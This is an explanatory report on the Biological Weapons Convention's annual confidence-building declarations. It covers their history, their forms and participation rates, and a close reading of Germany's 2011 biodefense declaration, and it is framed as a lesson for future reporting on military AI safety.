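# Biological Weapons Convention declarations on biodefense programs and high-containment laboratories, and what they suggest for reporting on military AI safety

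## The treaty, its permission for defense work, and the origin of the declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, which spread disease-causing organisms or poisons made by living things. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of such weapons, as the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) notes in *Biological Weapons Convention*, so a government could build and keep a biological arsenal without breaking the protocol. The United States had such an arsenal until President Nixon closed the American program in 1969.

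The BWC has no inspectors. Instead, since 1987, member states have been expected to exchange forms each year describing their most secure laboratories, their biodefense programs and a few related matters. Diplomats call these exchanges confidence-building measures (CBMs), and a state's completed forms for one year are its declaration. The nearly forty years of declarations are relevant to a newer idea, that states should report on the safety of their military AI, because governments would again be describing sensitive work that outsiders cannot easily see.

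### What Article I bans and what it permits

In Article I, the core of the treaty, the states parties (the states bound by it) undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents and toxins whose type or amount they cannot justify by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same commitment covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

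Article I does not list prohibited agents. It names neither anthrax nor plague, and it covers a microbe designed next year as fully as one known in 1972. Under this approach, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, whether a state may hold an agent depends on what the agent is for and on whether the type and quantity fit that purpose. This spared the negotiators a list that would have gone out of date, but it also means that an observer cannot tell whether a culture is lawful just by seeing it growing in a flask.

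The words "prophylactic" and "protective" allow for defense work. A state may develop vaccines, drugs, masks, detectors and decontamination methods to protect against biological weapons. The treaty also does not list "research" among the banned activities, so a state may study how a pathogen causes disease. The prohibition applies only once research becomes development, and the treaty does not define when that happens.

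Suppose an army laboratory grows the anthrax bacterium to test a vaccine for soldiers. To learn whether the vaccine works, the staff have to expose vaccinated animals to the live bacterium, and the animals have to inhale it because a soldier under attack probably would. The laboratory therefore needs a dangerous strain and a way to put it into the air inside a sealed chamber. All of this is lawful because the purpose is protective, the strain is one the vaccine must protect against, and the amount is what the trial requires. If the same staff grew the same strain and ran the same exposures because their government wanted to know how well it would work as a weapon, the work would breach the treaty, even though each step in the laboratory could look identical.

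The quantity of an agent is sometimes enough to show whether work is defensive, since no vaccine trial needs a warehouse of anthrax, but the treaty sets no limit in grams or liters. The type of agent can also help. A strain altered to resist antibiotics looks suspicious, although a government could reply that it wanted to test whether its drugs would still work against it. For much of a defense laboratory's work, the answer depends on purpose, and evidence of purpose is more likely to be in plans, budgets and orders than in the laboratory.

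Specialists call knowledge, equipment or activities dual use when they can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. Much of biology is dual use to some degree, and defense work is especially so, because protecting against a weapon requires understanding how it would behave.

Regulators use a separate scale, easily confused with this one, to guard against accidents. It grades laboratories from biosafety level 1 to biosafety level 4 by how well the building and working practices protect staff and contain microbes. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy people ill, level 2 is for agents of moderate risk such as *Salmonella*, and level 3 is for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Level 4 (BSL-4), or maximum containment, is for pathogens such as Marburg virus, which cause serious disease, spread between individuals and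 usually have no effective treatment or vaccine. Laboratories commonly handle anthrax at level 2 or 3, so a country could run a large anthrax program, lawful or otherwise, without any BSL-4 rooms.

Article IV of the convention requires each state party to take whatever measures it needs to prohibit and prevent biological weapons at home. Article V requires states parties to consult one another, bilaterally or as a group, to solve problems in applying the treaty. Article VI allows a state party that suspects a breach to ask the UN Security Council to investigate, and commits the others to cooperate with the investigation. Article X commits states parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology.

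### How many states belong

Recent sources put the number of states parties at either 189 or 190. The treaty's UN secretariat in Geneva, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, gives the lower figure in a background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025). The paper lists Comoros as the 188th state party, on 14 February 2025, and Kiribati as the 189th, on 20 May. CBW Events (2025), a reporting service that follows the treaty's meetings, has the same numbers, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), still gave 189 as of December 2025.

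The figure of 190 comes from *Biological weapons and health security threats*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which names the same two newcomers but counts one more party. The extra party is probably Taiwan. The notes to an earlier SIPRI list of treaties, *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), explain that SIPRI counts Taiwan as a party to the agreements Taiwan has ratified. UNODA's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States* includes the Cook Islands, Niue, the Holy See and the State of Palestine, but not Taiwan. This is a fairly safe inference, but SIPRI does not itself explain the difference this way. The right number for comparison with UN records of who submits declarations is 189.

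Eight states remain outside. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the treaty without ratifying it; Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

### From the 1986 agreement to the 2011 forms

The declarations come from the Review Conferences, the meetings held about every five years at which states parties assess the treaty and take decisions by consensus. The treaty text does not mention them. The Second Review Conference, in 1986, agreed to introduce an exchange of information to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology, according to UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), a handbook for the officials who fill in the forms. The first aim follows from how Article I works. If lawful and unlawful work can look alike, an innocent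 laboratory may alarm a neighboring state, and sharing information early may ease that alarm. This aim is modest, because a measure can clear up misunderstandings between honest states without being good at exposing a dishonest one.

Governments usually call the resulting commitment politically binding, meaning that they have agreed to it without making it part of the treaty or legally enforceable. They disagree about how much this obliges them to do.

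Scientific and technical experts met in April 1987 to work out the details. The exchange at first covered four subjects: data on high-containment laboratories, reports of unusual outbreaks of disease, the encouragement of publication, and the promotion of contacts between scientists. UNODA's current *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* still uses the words "continue to implement" for these four measures, which the Third Review Conference of 1991 took over from the earlier exchange.

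In the first years, states reported on their highest-containment laboratories but had no separate form for disclosing a national biodefense research program. The 1991 conference added one, with the stated aim of making such programs more transparent. It also added forms on national legislation, past weapons and defense programs, and vaccine production. The declarations then covered eight subjects under seven letters, because laboratories and biodefense programs share Form A.

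The Sixth Review Conference, in 2006, arranged for states to exchange the forms electronically, decided that each state party should name a national contact point, and created the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). The Seventh, in 2011, revised the forms to try to make reporting easier. It modified the laboratory part of Form A and the form on legislation, cut parts of the form on outbreaks, and deleted Form D, which had dealt with contacts between scientists. Part of Form D remains as an unlettered paragraph near the front of the set, encouraging states to share news of planned conferences and exchanges.

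That was the last change to the forms, so they predate CRISPR gene editing, which researchers introduced as a laboratory tool in 2012. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol had already halted in 2001, and since 2022 a Working Group of the states parties has been looking for other ways to strengthen the treaty. In August 2026 its members were still discussing how to handle proposals for updating or adding to the declarations, as CBW Events reported in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia wanted the text to provide for proposals already made, including its own on military laboratories overseas.

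### The present forms

Six lettered forms remain, with a gap where D used to be.

| Form | Subject | What the state reports |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories | Each facility with a maximum-containment laboratory, its funding and its work; if there is none, the highest biosafety level in use in the country |
| A, part 2 | Biodefense programs | Whether it has any; if so, their aims, funding, organization and main facilities |
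| B | Outbreaks | Outbreaks of infectious disease, and similar events caused by toxins, that seem to depart from the normal pattern |
| C | Publication | Its policy on publishing biological research, and relevant journals |
| E | Law | Whether it has laws, regulations or other measures on biological weapons, on exports and imports of pathogens and toxins, and on biosafety and biosecurity |
| F | Past programs | Offensive and defensive programs since 1 January 1946 |
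| G | Vaccines | Facilities that produce vaccines |

Some forms take much more work than others. A state with a large biodefense program has to fill in a separate sheet for each main facility, including floor areas and staff numbers. Form E is a grid of yes-or-no boxes, and a state need only be ready to supply copies of its laws if the ISU or another state party asks. On Form B, a state can link to a website that carries outbreak reports instead of answering. Form B also uses a loose definition, since the 2011 conference acknowledged that there is no universal standard for what counts as a deviation from the normal pattern. Form C has no questionnaire, only a recommendation that basic research should generally be unclassified and an invitation to describe national policy.

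A cover sheet, which officials sometimes call Form 0, comes before the lettered forms. For each measure, a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on this sheet. If it ticks "nothing new to declare", it adds the year of its last declaration on the subject. A small country with no relevant facilities can therefore complete much of its declaration by ticking boxes on a single page, but so can a country whose officials did not look carefully for such facilities.

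States consider it particularly important to report outbreaks on Form B when they occur near a laboratory that falls under Form A, presumably because an escape is one possible cause. Form F is the only form with a question about offensive programs, and that question is about past programs. No form includes a question about whether a state is developing biological weapons now. Every state party has already promised not to, and a state that was breaking the promise would be unlikely to admit it on a form.

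### How a declaration reaches other states

The national contact point, which may be a named official or an office in a ministry, prepares the declaration, but other bodies hold most of the information. The health ministry may know about high-containment laboratories for human disease and the agriculture ministry about those for animals, while the defense ministry holds any information on biodefense. Some data exist only at provincial level. UNODA advises contact points to find helpers in each ministry, bring them together in January, send reminders in early February and have a full draft by mid-March. It also recommends writing to universities and trade associations and searching the internet for basic information on laboratories. This advice suggests that the official who signs off a declaration may not have a complete register of the country's laboratories, so the declaration can contain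 unintentional errors.

Declarations are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. Late declarations are acceptable, and a state that cannot finish in time may send what it has and add the rest later. According to UNODA's *How to submit*, to use the electronic platform, a government first asks the ISU for log-ins by note verbale, a formal written diplomatic message, and its representatives can then submit the declaration as a PDF. States can still send paper copies by post.

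Declarations go to the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) in Geneva, which the 2022 Review Conference decided to enlarge from three staff members to four. The unit is part of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), but the states parties pay for it. Its other duties include supporting the treaty's meetings and maintaining a database of offers and requests for assistance. By contrast, the treaty banning chemical weapons has its own international organization to implement it.

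Under the arrangements that UNODA described in 2015, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (ISU) places each declaration on a part of its website that only states parties can open. If the submitting state objects, the ISU circulates the document on disc or paper instead. Some states also choose to make their declarations public. The electronic platform that the ISU introduced in 2024 also archives every declaration since 1987.

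The ISU collects the declarations and passes them on, but it has no mandate to judge whether they are accurate or complete, so critical review falls to the other states parties. A government that finds something odd in another state's declaration has to raise the matter itself, either directly or through the consultations that Article V provides for.

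## A politically binding duty: what it requires and how many states comply

The commitment to declare each year dates from the final declaration of the 1986 Review Conference, under which states parties "are to implement, on the basis of mutual co-operation" the agreed exchange of information (quoted in CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6*, 2025). The conference also called the measures politically binding, so other governments can press a state diplomatically to comply, but nobody can legally enforce them.

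### Two readings of "politically binding"

Delegations disagree about whether a state that submits no declaration has failed to meet a duty. For *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed diplomats and independent experts and found substantial support for both answers, including within national delegations.

Those who see a duty point out that the Review Conferences adopted the measures by consensus, without any state blocking them. Several interviewees added that the conferences set the treaty's annual financial contributions and meeting dates in the same way, through decisions that aren't in the treaty text. A government that accepts those decisions as binding has no obvious ground for treating the measures as optional.

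Those who see no duty argue that a state is bound only by what it has accepted in law. Because the treaty does not mention the forms, they consider submitting them a courtesy, however often the conferences recommend it. The wording of the conferences' decisions can support either view. "Are to implement" reads like an instruction, but "on the basis of mutual co-operation" softens it. Later Review Conferences have "urged" or "called upon" all states parties to submit, as Daniel Feakes, the head of the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), reminded delegates in August 2025 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025, a speech-recognition transcript). Urging sounds weaker than requiring, but diplomats also urge states to obey treaties they have ratified, so the verb does not settle whether submission is a duty.

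A state can consider the measures voluntary and still submit declarations. Algeria told the same meeting that the measures are voluntary by nature, but said it completes a comprehensive declaration every year and treats this as a priority. However, Shearer and colleagues report that disagreement over whether the measures are voluntary has affected some governments' decisions about whether to submit.

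A government that accepts the duty must still work out for itself much of what the duty requires. No rule sets a minimum for what a declaration must contain, and a state may send a single form. It is also unclear when the duty begins. In August 2025, Germany asked whether a state that had just joined the treaty should first report on the year it joined or the year before. Feakes had no precise answer and said it depended partly on the states themselves.

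A state that does not submit a declaration faces no penalty. The ISU reports on participation and sends out notices about the annual submissions, and UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024) lists the states that have submitted. Anyone can therefore see which states are missing, which may embarrass a government that cares about its standing in Geneva.

### What a legal duty would change

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes declarations a legal duty, and staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements it, question what states declare. In 2024 an OPCW team held three rounds of consultations with Syria about its chemical weapons. At the end of that year 19 issues remained unresolved, some of serious concern, according to UNODA. The legal duty had not produced a full account from Syria, but it gave the OPCW grounds to keep asking. Under the Biological Weapons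 Convention, another government would have to raise the matter, and the state concerned could reply that it was never legally required to make a declaration.

Because of this difference, some diplomats avoid calling the biological forms "declarations". Feakes told delegates that the measures "are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". He meant "declarations" in the stricter sense of statements that a treaty requires and that others can use to judge compliance.

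States do not always report even when a treaty requires it. The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for international transfers of conventional weapons, requires its members to report on certain transfers. The European Union told the treaty's members in August 2026 that reporting remains low, according to the Brussels Times article *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures* (2026). The EU proposed technical assistance and political outreach as remedies, which suggests that some of the obstacles are the same ones that keep states from submitting biological declarations.

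Some delegations would like to end the argument over "politically binding" by making the biological declarations compulsory. Several speakers supported this in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Many of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees would accept a legal duty only as part of a wider agreement that included verification, which is much harder to reach. The Working Group decides by consensus, and CBW Events reported that in August 2026 the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification. The group's last scheduled session is from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of the Review Conference due in 2027.

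### How many states declare

Few states took part in the first exchange in 1987. Participation reached a minor peak in 2016, when a Review Conference drew attention to the subject, dipped in 2017 and has risen since. Shearer and colleagues found from the ISU's records that no more than half of the states parties submitted a declaration in any year before 2021. The number of states submitting one passed 100 for the first time in 2023.

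In 2024 the ISU received 113 declarations, a record at the time. CBW Events (2024) recorded that Tuvalu and Micronesia had brought the number of states parties to 187 that summer, so about 60 percent declared. By mid-August 2025 the ISU had 102 declarations from 189 states parties, 14 more than on the same date a year earlier, and Feakes expected another record that year. His comparison implies that the ISU had about 88 declarations by mid-August 2024, four months after the deadline, and received another 25 before the count ended.

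Shearer and colleagues count 104 declarations for 2023, while CBW Events counts 106. The difference is probably due in part to four states that each filed two documents. Belgium and the United States each sent one version for the public and one for other states parties only, while Canada and Tajikistan each filed in two languages. Shearer and colleagues counted each of these states once. Counting every document would give 108, so the double filings explain the figure of 106 only if the count included just two of the four extra documents. A couple of late submissions could also explain the difference. There were 185 states parties at the time, so 56 or 57 percent of them filed declarations, depending on the count.

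Feakes's presentation, in the United Nations transcript, also allows a comparison of 2020 with the first seven and a half months of 2025.

| | 2020 | 2025, to mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations received by the 15 April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| States declaring for the first time | 1 | 9 |
| States parties that had never declared | 62 | 35 |

Participation has therefore broadened, but it is still irregular. Sixty-three states parties, a third of the membership, submitted a declaration every year from 2020 to 2025. Thirty-five have never submitted one. The remaining 91 or so have submitted at least once, but either missed at least one of those six years or joined the treaty too recently to have a full record.

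States that submit one declaration tend to keep submitting them. Shearer and colleagues looked at 128 states that had made their first declaration by 2020 and found that 88 (69 percent) went on to submit in at least half of the following years. Without the early adopters, which had submitted consistently since the first five years, the proportion was still 60 percent. Some of this persistence may reflect which states start, since a government with the staff to produce a first declaration probably has the staff to produce a second.

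Feakes attributed the recent rise largely to training and outreach, along with greater interest among governments. He warned that the progress could be lost if donors stopped paying, because voluntary contributions fund most of the outreach.

### What a submission can contain

The totals include every government that submitted a declaration, regardless of how much it disclosed. A government that describes several biodefense facilities in detail counts the same toward the total of 113 as one that ticks "nothing to declare" beside every item on the cover sheet.

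The box for "nothing new to declare" also makes declarations harder to interpret. If a state described a laboratory in 2016 and has ticked this box every year since, a reader has to find the 2016 declaration to learn anything about the laboratory. Even then, the reader cannot tell whether officials asked the laboratory each year if anything had changed or just copied the previous year's tick. Many officials do start from the previous year's declaration, as several delegations told Shearer and colleagues. This saves work but makes it easy to carry an old answer forward. The ISU has noticed that states fill in the cover sheet in different ways, so the same tick may mean different things in two declarations.

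Partial declarations also count. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a newcomer submits whichever forms it can and adds others in later years. Supporters reasonably argue that some information is better than none, but under this approach the number of declarations could rise while the average declaration contains less.

Most of the declarations are also closed to the public. Of the 104 declarations that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023, the public could read 31, which came from about a sixth of the states parties. As of August 2025, 35 percent of that year's declarations were public, and Feakes put the usual public share at roughly 40 percent.

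The restrictions do not always reflect a considered judgment about secrecy. Some governments may not know that their declarations are restricted, according to several people Shearer and colleagues interviewed, and others may have chosen restriction years ago and never reconsidered it. Interviewees also pointed out that states routinely disclose similar or more sensitive information elsewhere, for instance in public health assessments. One solution is to file two versions, as Belgium and the United States do, so that a government can withhold the sensitive parts and publish the rest.

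Restricting a declaration also makes it harder for other governments to read. States may write in any of the six official UN languages, and the ISU does not translate what they send. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for human translators, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. The 2024 electronic platform offers machine translation, but when the ISU announced it, the feature worked only on public declarations because it relied on outside software.

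### Why states stay away

The fullest evidence on absent states comes from Shearer and colleagues, who held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024. Of the 53, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The interviewers used a prepared guide but let each person focus on what they knew best, and they promised not to attribute remarks to individuals. Four team members then sorted the remarks under 73 headings and compared how often each subject came up.

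The explanations for not declaring come mostly from officials whose governments do declare, which is an important weakness of the sample. The team invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and 11 states parties declined to take part. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that declare regularly, three with states that had only recently begun, one with a state that declares on and off, and only two with states that had declared rarely or never. Feakes told delegates that the ISU had also heard little from states that do not declare about their specific reasons.

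Subject to that caution, interviewees named effort as a major barrier, especially for a first declaration, when officials must still find out who holds the information. Later declarations take much less work because officials already have the contacts. Lesotho was at that first stage in December 2024, when it told the Working Group that it had a draft of its first declaration, according to CBW Events.

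In late 2024, the ISU surveyed participants at a Geneva workshop for national contact points, and about 60 of the roughly 90 responded. A third said they spent more than two weeks on their country's declaration, and another fifth said about two weeks. The largest group, 42 percent, had worked on declarations for only one or two years. Almost half said they needed guidance or significant help. These officials had come to a workshop on the subject, so officials in states that ignore the declarations are probably even less prepared.

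Some contact points also lack the authority to demand information within their own countries, which Feakes listed among the common obstacles, along with shortages of staff and time. A foreign ministry official may have no law to cite when a defense ministry or a private laboratory declines to answer. The official then has to rely on persuasion, as other governments do when a state does not submit a declaration.

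Other reporting duties add to the burden. In a small government, the same few people may also have to report on how the country implements Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, and prepare the annual self-assessment under the International Health Regulations. These reports overlap with the biological declarations, so a well-organized government could reuse some of the material. But this would require an official who knows all of the reporting systems well, and the governments under most strain are the least likely to have one.

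Effort alone does not seem to explain why so many states submit no declaration. A few weeks of one official's time is a real burden for a small ministry, but governments accept burdens of that size when they expect something in return. Interviewees said that many states doubt the declarations are worth the trouble, because so many countries are missing, because the contents may be incomplete or wrong, and because few people analyze them. The workshop answers support that last point. Asked how often they looked at other countries' declarations, 29 percent of the contact points said never, 30 percent hardly ever, 34 percent sometimes and 7 percent regularly. Since even the people who write the declarations seldom read anyone else's, a minister could reasonably doubt that other countries would notice if theirs were missing.

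Low participation can sustain itself, because each missing declaration makes the collection less useful and gives the next government less reason to contribute. Yet officials who take part describe benefits that an absent government might not expect. By collecting the information, they learn which laboratories their country has and where its laws have gaps. For poorer countries, a declaration can also bring offers of cooperation or assistance.

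### Whether silence is a warning sign

In 2024, 74 of the 187 states parties sent no declaration. The record gives little reason to suspect a state of hiding something just because it did not send one.

A state's failure to submit a declaration is weak evidence that it has a secret weapons program. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four of the 187 states had such programs. If those four were as likely to declare as any other state, a state that did not declare would have the same 2 percent chance of having a program as any other. If none of the four ever declared, all of them would be among the 74 states that did not declare, and about 5 percent of those 74 would have programs. Even in that extreme case, an observer who accused one of the 74 at random would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

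The extreme case is also implausible. A government with a secret program would have good reason to send something, because ticking the boxes on a cover sheet takes little effort and keeps the country on the public list of participants. It could also send a false declaration, since the ISU does not check what states submit.

The recent growth in participation fits the view that most states that don't submit declarations lack the capacity to do so. Since 2022 the ISU has run 55 training activities with 1,888 participants from 145 states parties, and many countries have since declared for the first time. Training is unlikely to persuade a government that was staying away to conceal a weapons program. In August 2025 Bhutan said that many small states lack sustained technical capacity rather than political will. The evidence is not conclusive, because the training reached most states parties,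 leaving no good comparison group, and interest in the declarations was also growing for other reasons. The new participants may also differ from the 35 states that have never declared. As more states that were only short of staff begin to declare, those that still don't may increasingly have other reasons.

A missing declaration is more informative when a shortage of officials, the usual explanation, is implausible. That would be the case for a country with large laboratories, a substantial biodefense budget and a well-staffed foreign ministry, or for one that had declared every year for two decades and then stopped. Neither case would prove a violation, since the government might regard the forms as voluntary or be in a political quarrel, but either would justify a question from another state party.

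Governments seem to worry more about particular activities than about missing declarations. In the debate on 14 August 2025, Russia complained that states with military biological work in other countries do not report it on the existing forms, and Belarus asked for information about a new biotechnology park in neighboring Lithuania. Neither complained that any country had failed to submit a declaration.

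## Declaring a biodefense program

Part 2 of Form A covers biodefense, which is research and development to protect people, animals or plants against biological weapons. Biodefense is the lawful activity that looks most like a weapons program, because its laboratories hold pathogens that an attacker might choose, its scientists study how those pathogens infect and spread, and defense ministries often fund it.

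Most states with biodefense programs recognize a special responsibility to be open about them, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Increasing transparency in biodefence*. The consortium, a network of European research institutes, considers a fully effective verification system exceptionally difficult to achieve, but argues that various actions by a state can together, over time, give a reasonable indication of its intentions. Answering Part 2 in full would be one such action.

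### The program as a whole

In Part 2, the state first reports whether it has any national program of biodefense research and development, on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A state without one submits a "null report" and has nothing further to declare in Part 2.

A state that answers yes describes each program's objectives, main lines of research, total funding and funding sources. It reports whether companies, universities or other non-defense laboratories do some of the work under contract, what share of the funding they receive and what they do with it. It also supplies an organization chart that shows who reports to whom and where each laboratory fits.

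Germany's declaration for 2011 is a good example of a full answer. UNODA reproduced much of it, with some adaptation, as a model for other countries. The figures are old, but states still answer the same questions today. Germany declared that it had a biodefense program and described work under three ministries.

| Ministry | Declared work | Funding in 2011 | Share spent through contractors or non-defense facilities |
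|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Prevention, diagnosis, detection, toxins, decontamination and physical protection | About €9.13 million | About 13% |
| Health | Research at the Centre for Biological Security, part of the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency | About €5.9 million | Less than 1% |
| Interior | Two workshops on laboratory tests for detecting pathogens | About €5,179 | 100% |

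A reader can check some of these figures against each other. The defense ministry reported that about €7.95 million of its money went to the armed forces' own institutions. That leaves €1.18 million, which is indeed 13 percent of the total.

The interior ministry's figure is harder to read because the declaration gives it as "5.179 €". In German notation the point separates thousands, so the sum is a little over five thousand euros, which is plausible for two workshops. But the health ministry's figure in the same declaration, "5.9 million", uses the point as a decimal. A foreign reader could therefore take the interior ministry's figure for about five euros, or suspect that the word "million" was left out, which would make its program almost as large as the health ministry's. No official in Geneva is responsible for asking the German government to clarify the figure.

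The organization chart is useful because it shows whether a laboratory reports to an army's medical service or to a weapons command. Germany's defense ministry directed readers to its medical service's website, where it published summaries of all its projects in medical defense against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A government could hide an offensive project under a medical command, but it would have to keep the secret from many more doctors.

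### The sheet for each facility

The state then fills in a separate sheet for each main facility. Germany attached four sheets for defense ministry facilities and one for the Centre for Biological Security. UNODA's example includes the sheet for the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology, a German armed forces laboratory in Munich.

The sheet starts with the facility's name and location. Germany gave both a street address and map coordinates. The sheet then lists the floor area of the laboratories at each level of containment. The Munich institute had 1,258 square meters at biosafety level 2, 67 at level 3 and none at level 4.

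The institute employed 65 people, 41 military and 24 civilian. There were 21 scientists, 38 technicians and 6 administrative and support staff, and four contractors also worked there. The state also lists the scientific disciplines of the staff. Germany's list ran from veterinary medicine to epidemiology and contained no engineering. This is mildly reassuring, since a weapons program would at some point need engineers to design production equipment and munitions, although they could have been working somewhere else.

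Funding came to about €5 million, all from the defense ministry. Germany put 40 percent under research, 25 percent under development, and 25 percent under test and evaluation, the sheet's three standard lines. It added a line for education and training with the remaining 10 percent. A development budget is not suspicious in itself. Article I bans developing biological weapons, but turning a research result into a diagnostic kit is also development.

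The state also outlines the facility's publication policy and lists the papers the facility published in the previous 12 months. The Munich institute published in scientific journals and wrote reports for the defense ministry. Its papers for 2011 included a genetic study of anthrax strains from Bulgaria and a report on a camel in Bahrain naturally infected with the glanders bacterium.

The last item is a short description of the defense work, including the microbes and toxins under study. Staff in Munich were developing rapid ways to detect and identify several families of viruses and six groups of bacteria, including the groups that contain the causes of anthrax, plague and tularemia. They were also studying how the immune system responds to some of the bacteria and building genetic databases for forensic typing, which helps investigators trace a strain's origin.

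The state must also mention any outdoor studies of biological aerosols, which are clouds of fine particles that people can inhale. A defense laboratory might release a harmless microbe outdoors to test a detector, but a weapons designer would want similar trials to learn how far an agent travels. Germany reported that it had conducted no outdoor studies.

UNODA warns that the answers on a sheet like this may have to come from building managers, personnel offices, finance staff and technical managers. It advises ministries to appoint one person at each site to gather them.

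### What a foreign analyst could learn

An analyst in another country would learn the rough scale of the Munich institute. Its budget came to about €77,000 per employee, which had to cover salaries, supplies and equipment, so little would have been left for a large production plant. The analyst could also add up the four defense sheets. If the other three facilities together spent far more or far less than the €2.95 million remaining from the armed forces' €7.95 million after Munich's share, the analyst would have reason to ask Germany for an explanation.

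An analyst would learn more from comparing declarations across years than from reading a single one. If the 67 square meters of level 3 space had grown to 700, or if the scientists had stopped publishing, the analyst would want to know why. Publications are especially useful because they are independent of the declaration, so anyone can search for the institute's papers and see whether its scientists work on pathogens missing from the sheet.

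The German declaration also seems inconsistent. The Munich staff were working on detecting filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola and Marburg. Work with the live viruses normally requires a level 4 laboratory, which the Munich institute did not have. The institute also stated that its program covered only organisms in risk groups 1 to 3, but Ebola and Marburg belong to group 4. The staff probably worked with killed virus or pieces of its genetic material, which are enough for developing many detection tests. They might also have used a partner's laboratory. A foreign government could ask Berlin about this without accusing anyone, and the founders of the exchange hoped governments would use the declarations this way.

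The analyst could not learn how much of any pathogen the institute kept. The sheet has no line for stocks, for the size of fermenters (vessels for growing microbes in bulk) or for indoor chambers where staff expose animals to aerosols. The analyst also would not see the reports that went only to the defense ministry. Whether the work is lawful depends on its purpose, and the analyst would have only Germany's own description of that purpose. The low budget, the lack of engineers and the open publications fit that description and would make a large weapons effort in the same building hard to hide, but they would do much less to rule out a single secret experiment.

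### What counts as biodefense

The forms list the areas that a biodefense program would include, but they don't define biodefense. The areas are prevention, diagnosis, treatment, detection, decontamination, physical protection, the study of toxins, research on how microbes cause disease, aerobiology (the study of how microbes behave in the air), and "other related research". Almost all of this work also goes on in ordinary public health. A hospital laboratory that can diagnose plague could be preparing for an attack or for a traveler with a fever, so each government has to decide which of its laboratories serve defense.

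UNODA advises officials that the defense ministry will almost always be responsible for a biodefense program, but that ministries in charge of civil defense, counterterrorism or homeland security may also run biological research. Germany took this broad view and declared the health ministry's Centre for Biological Security as biodefense, although the centre prepares for unusual outbreaks and imported diseases as well as deliberate attacks. If Germany had counted only the defense ministry's work, it would have declared €9.1 million in spending instead of about €15 million, even though the laboratories' work would have been the same.

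Australia defined its biodefense program differently. An entry in UNODA's guide describes a laboratory in Sydney that tests samples for suspected bioterrorism agents, including anthrax and ricin, for the state of New South Wales. Australia listed it as a high-containment laboratory with no defense funding, and did not add the note that marks a participant in a biodefense program. Both countries' definitions are reasonable, but an analyst who compares their biodefense programs is partly comparing those definitions.

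For the same reason, the number of states that answer yes would be hard to interpret, and there appears to be no current public count. Shearer and colleagues point out that the treaty has no formal capacity to compile or summarize what states declare. Outside researchers can read only the minority of declarations that are public, and some have gathered their own information instead. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor 2014*, a civil-society publication, reports on individual countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom.

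The phrase "jurisdiction or control anywhere" covers a laboratory that a state runs on foreign soil, but it is less clear whether it covers one that a state funds and another government owns and staffs. The host has jurisdiction, and the funding government can argue that it does not control the laboratory. Russia's complaint about unreported military work overseas is partly about such arrangements.

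Once a state has settled what its program includes, it has to decide which facilities need a sheet. According to the UNODA text of the forms, these are the facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to the program, but the text does not define "substantial." This criterion is also based on the share of a facility's resources that goes to the program, while a foreign government might care more about the share of the program that the facility carries out.

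A national laboratory with a budget of $500 million might spend $20 million on biodefense, in a country whose whole program costs $40 million. The laboratory would do half of the country's biodefense work, but because this takes up only 4 percent of its resources, the government could decide that it needs no sheet. A small company that spends $1.5 million of its $2 million budget on the same program would clearly need one. However, the explanatory text above the form calls for information on government facilities where the program "is concentrated", which suggests that the laboratory should have a sheet too. A government could therefore cite the form to leave the laboratory out or the explanatory text to include it.

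Facilities that also do non-defense work report only the space used for defense. This is fair to a university that rents one corridor to the army, but it can hide how much other laboratory space a facility has. If a center has 2,000 square meters at level 3 and uses a tenth of it for defense, it declares only 200. The other 1,800 need not appear anywhere in the declaration, because the general laboratory section of Form A covers floor area only at maximum containment. Work on anthrax does not require maximum containment, so a secret program would be most likely to operate in this unreported space.

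### Three American projects

US research raised the hardest questions about the limits of biodefense. On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described three secret projects in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*.

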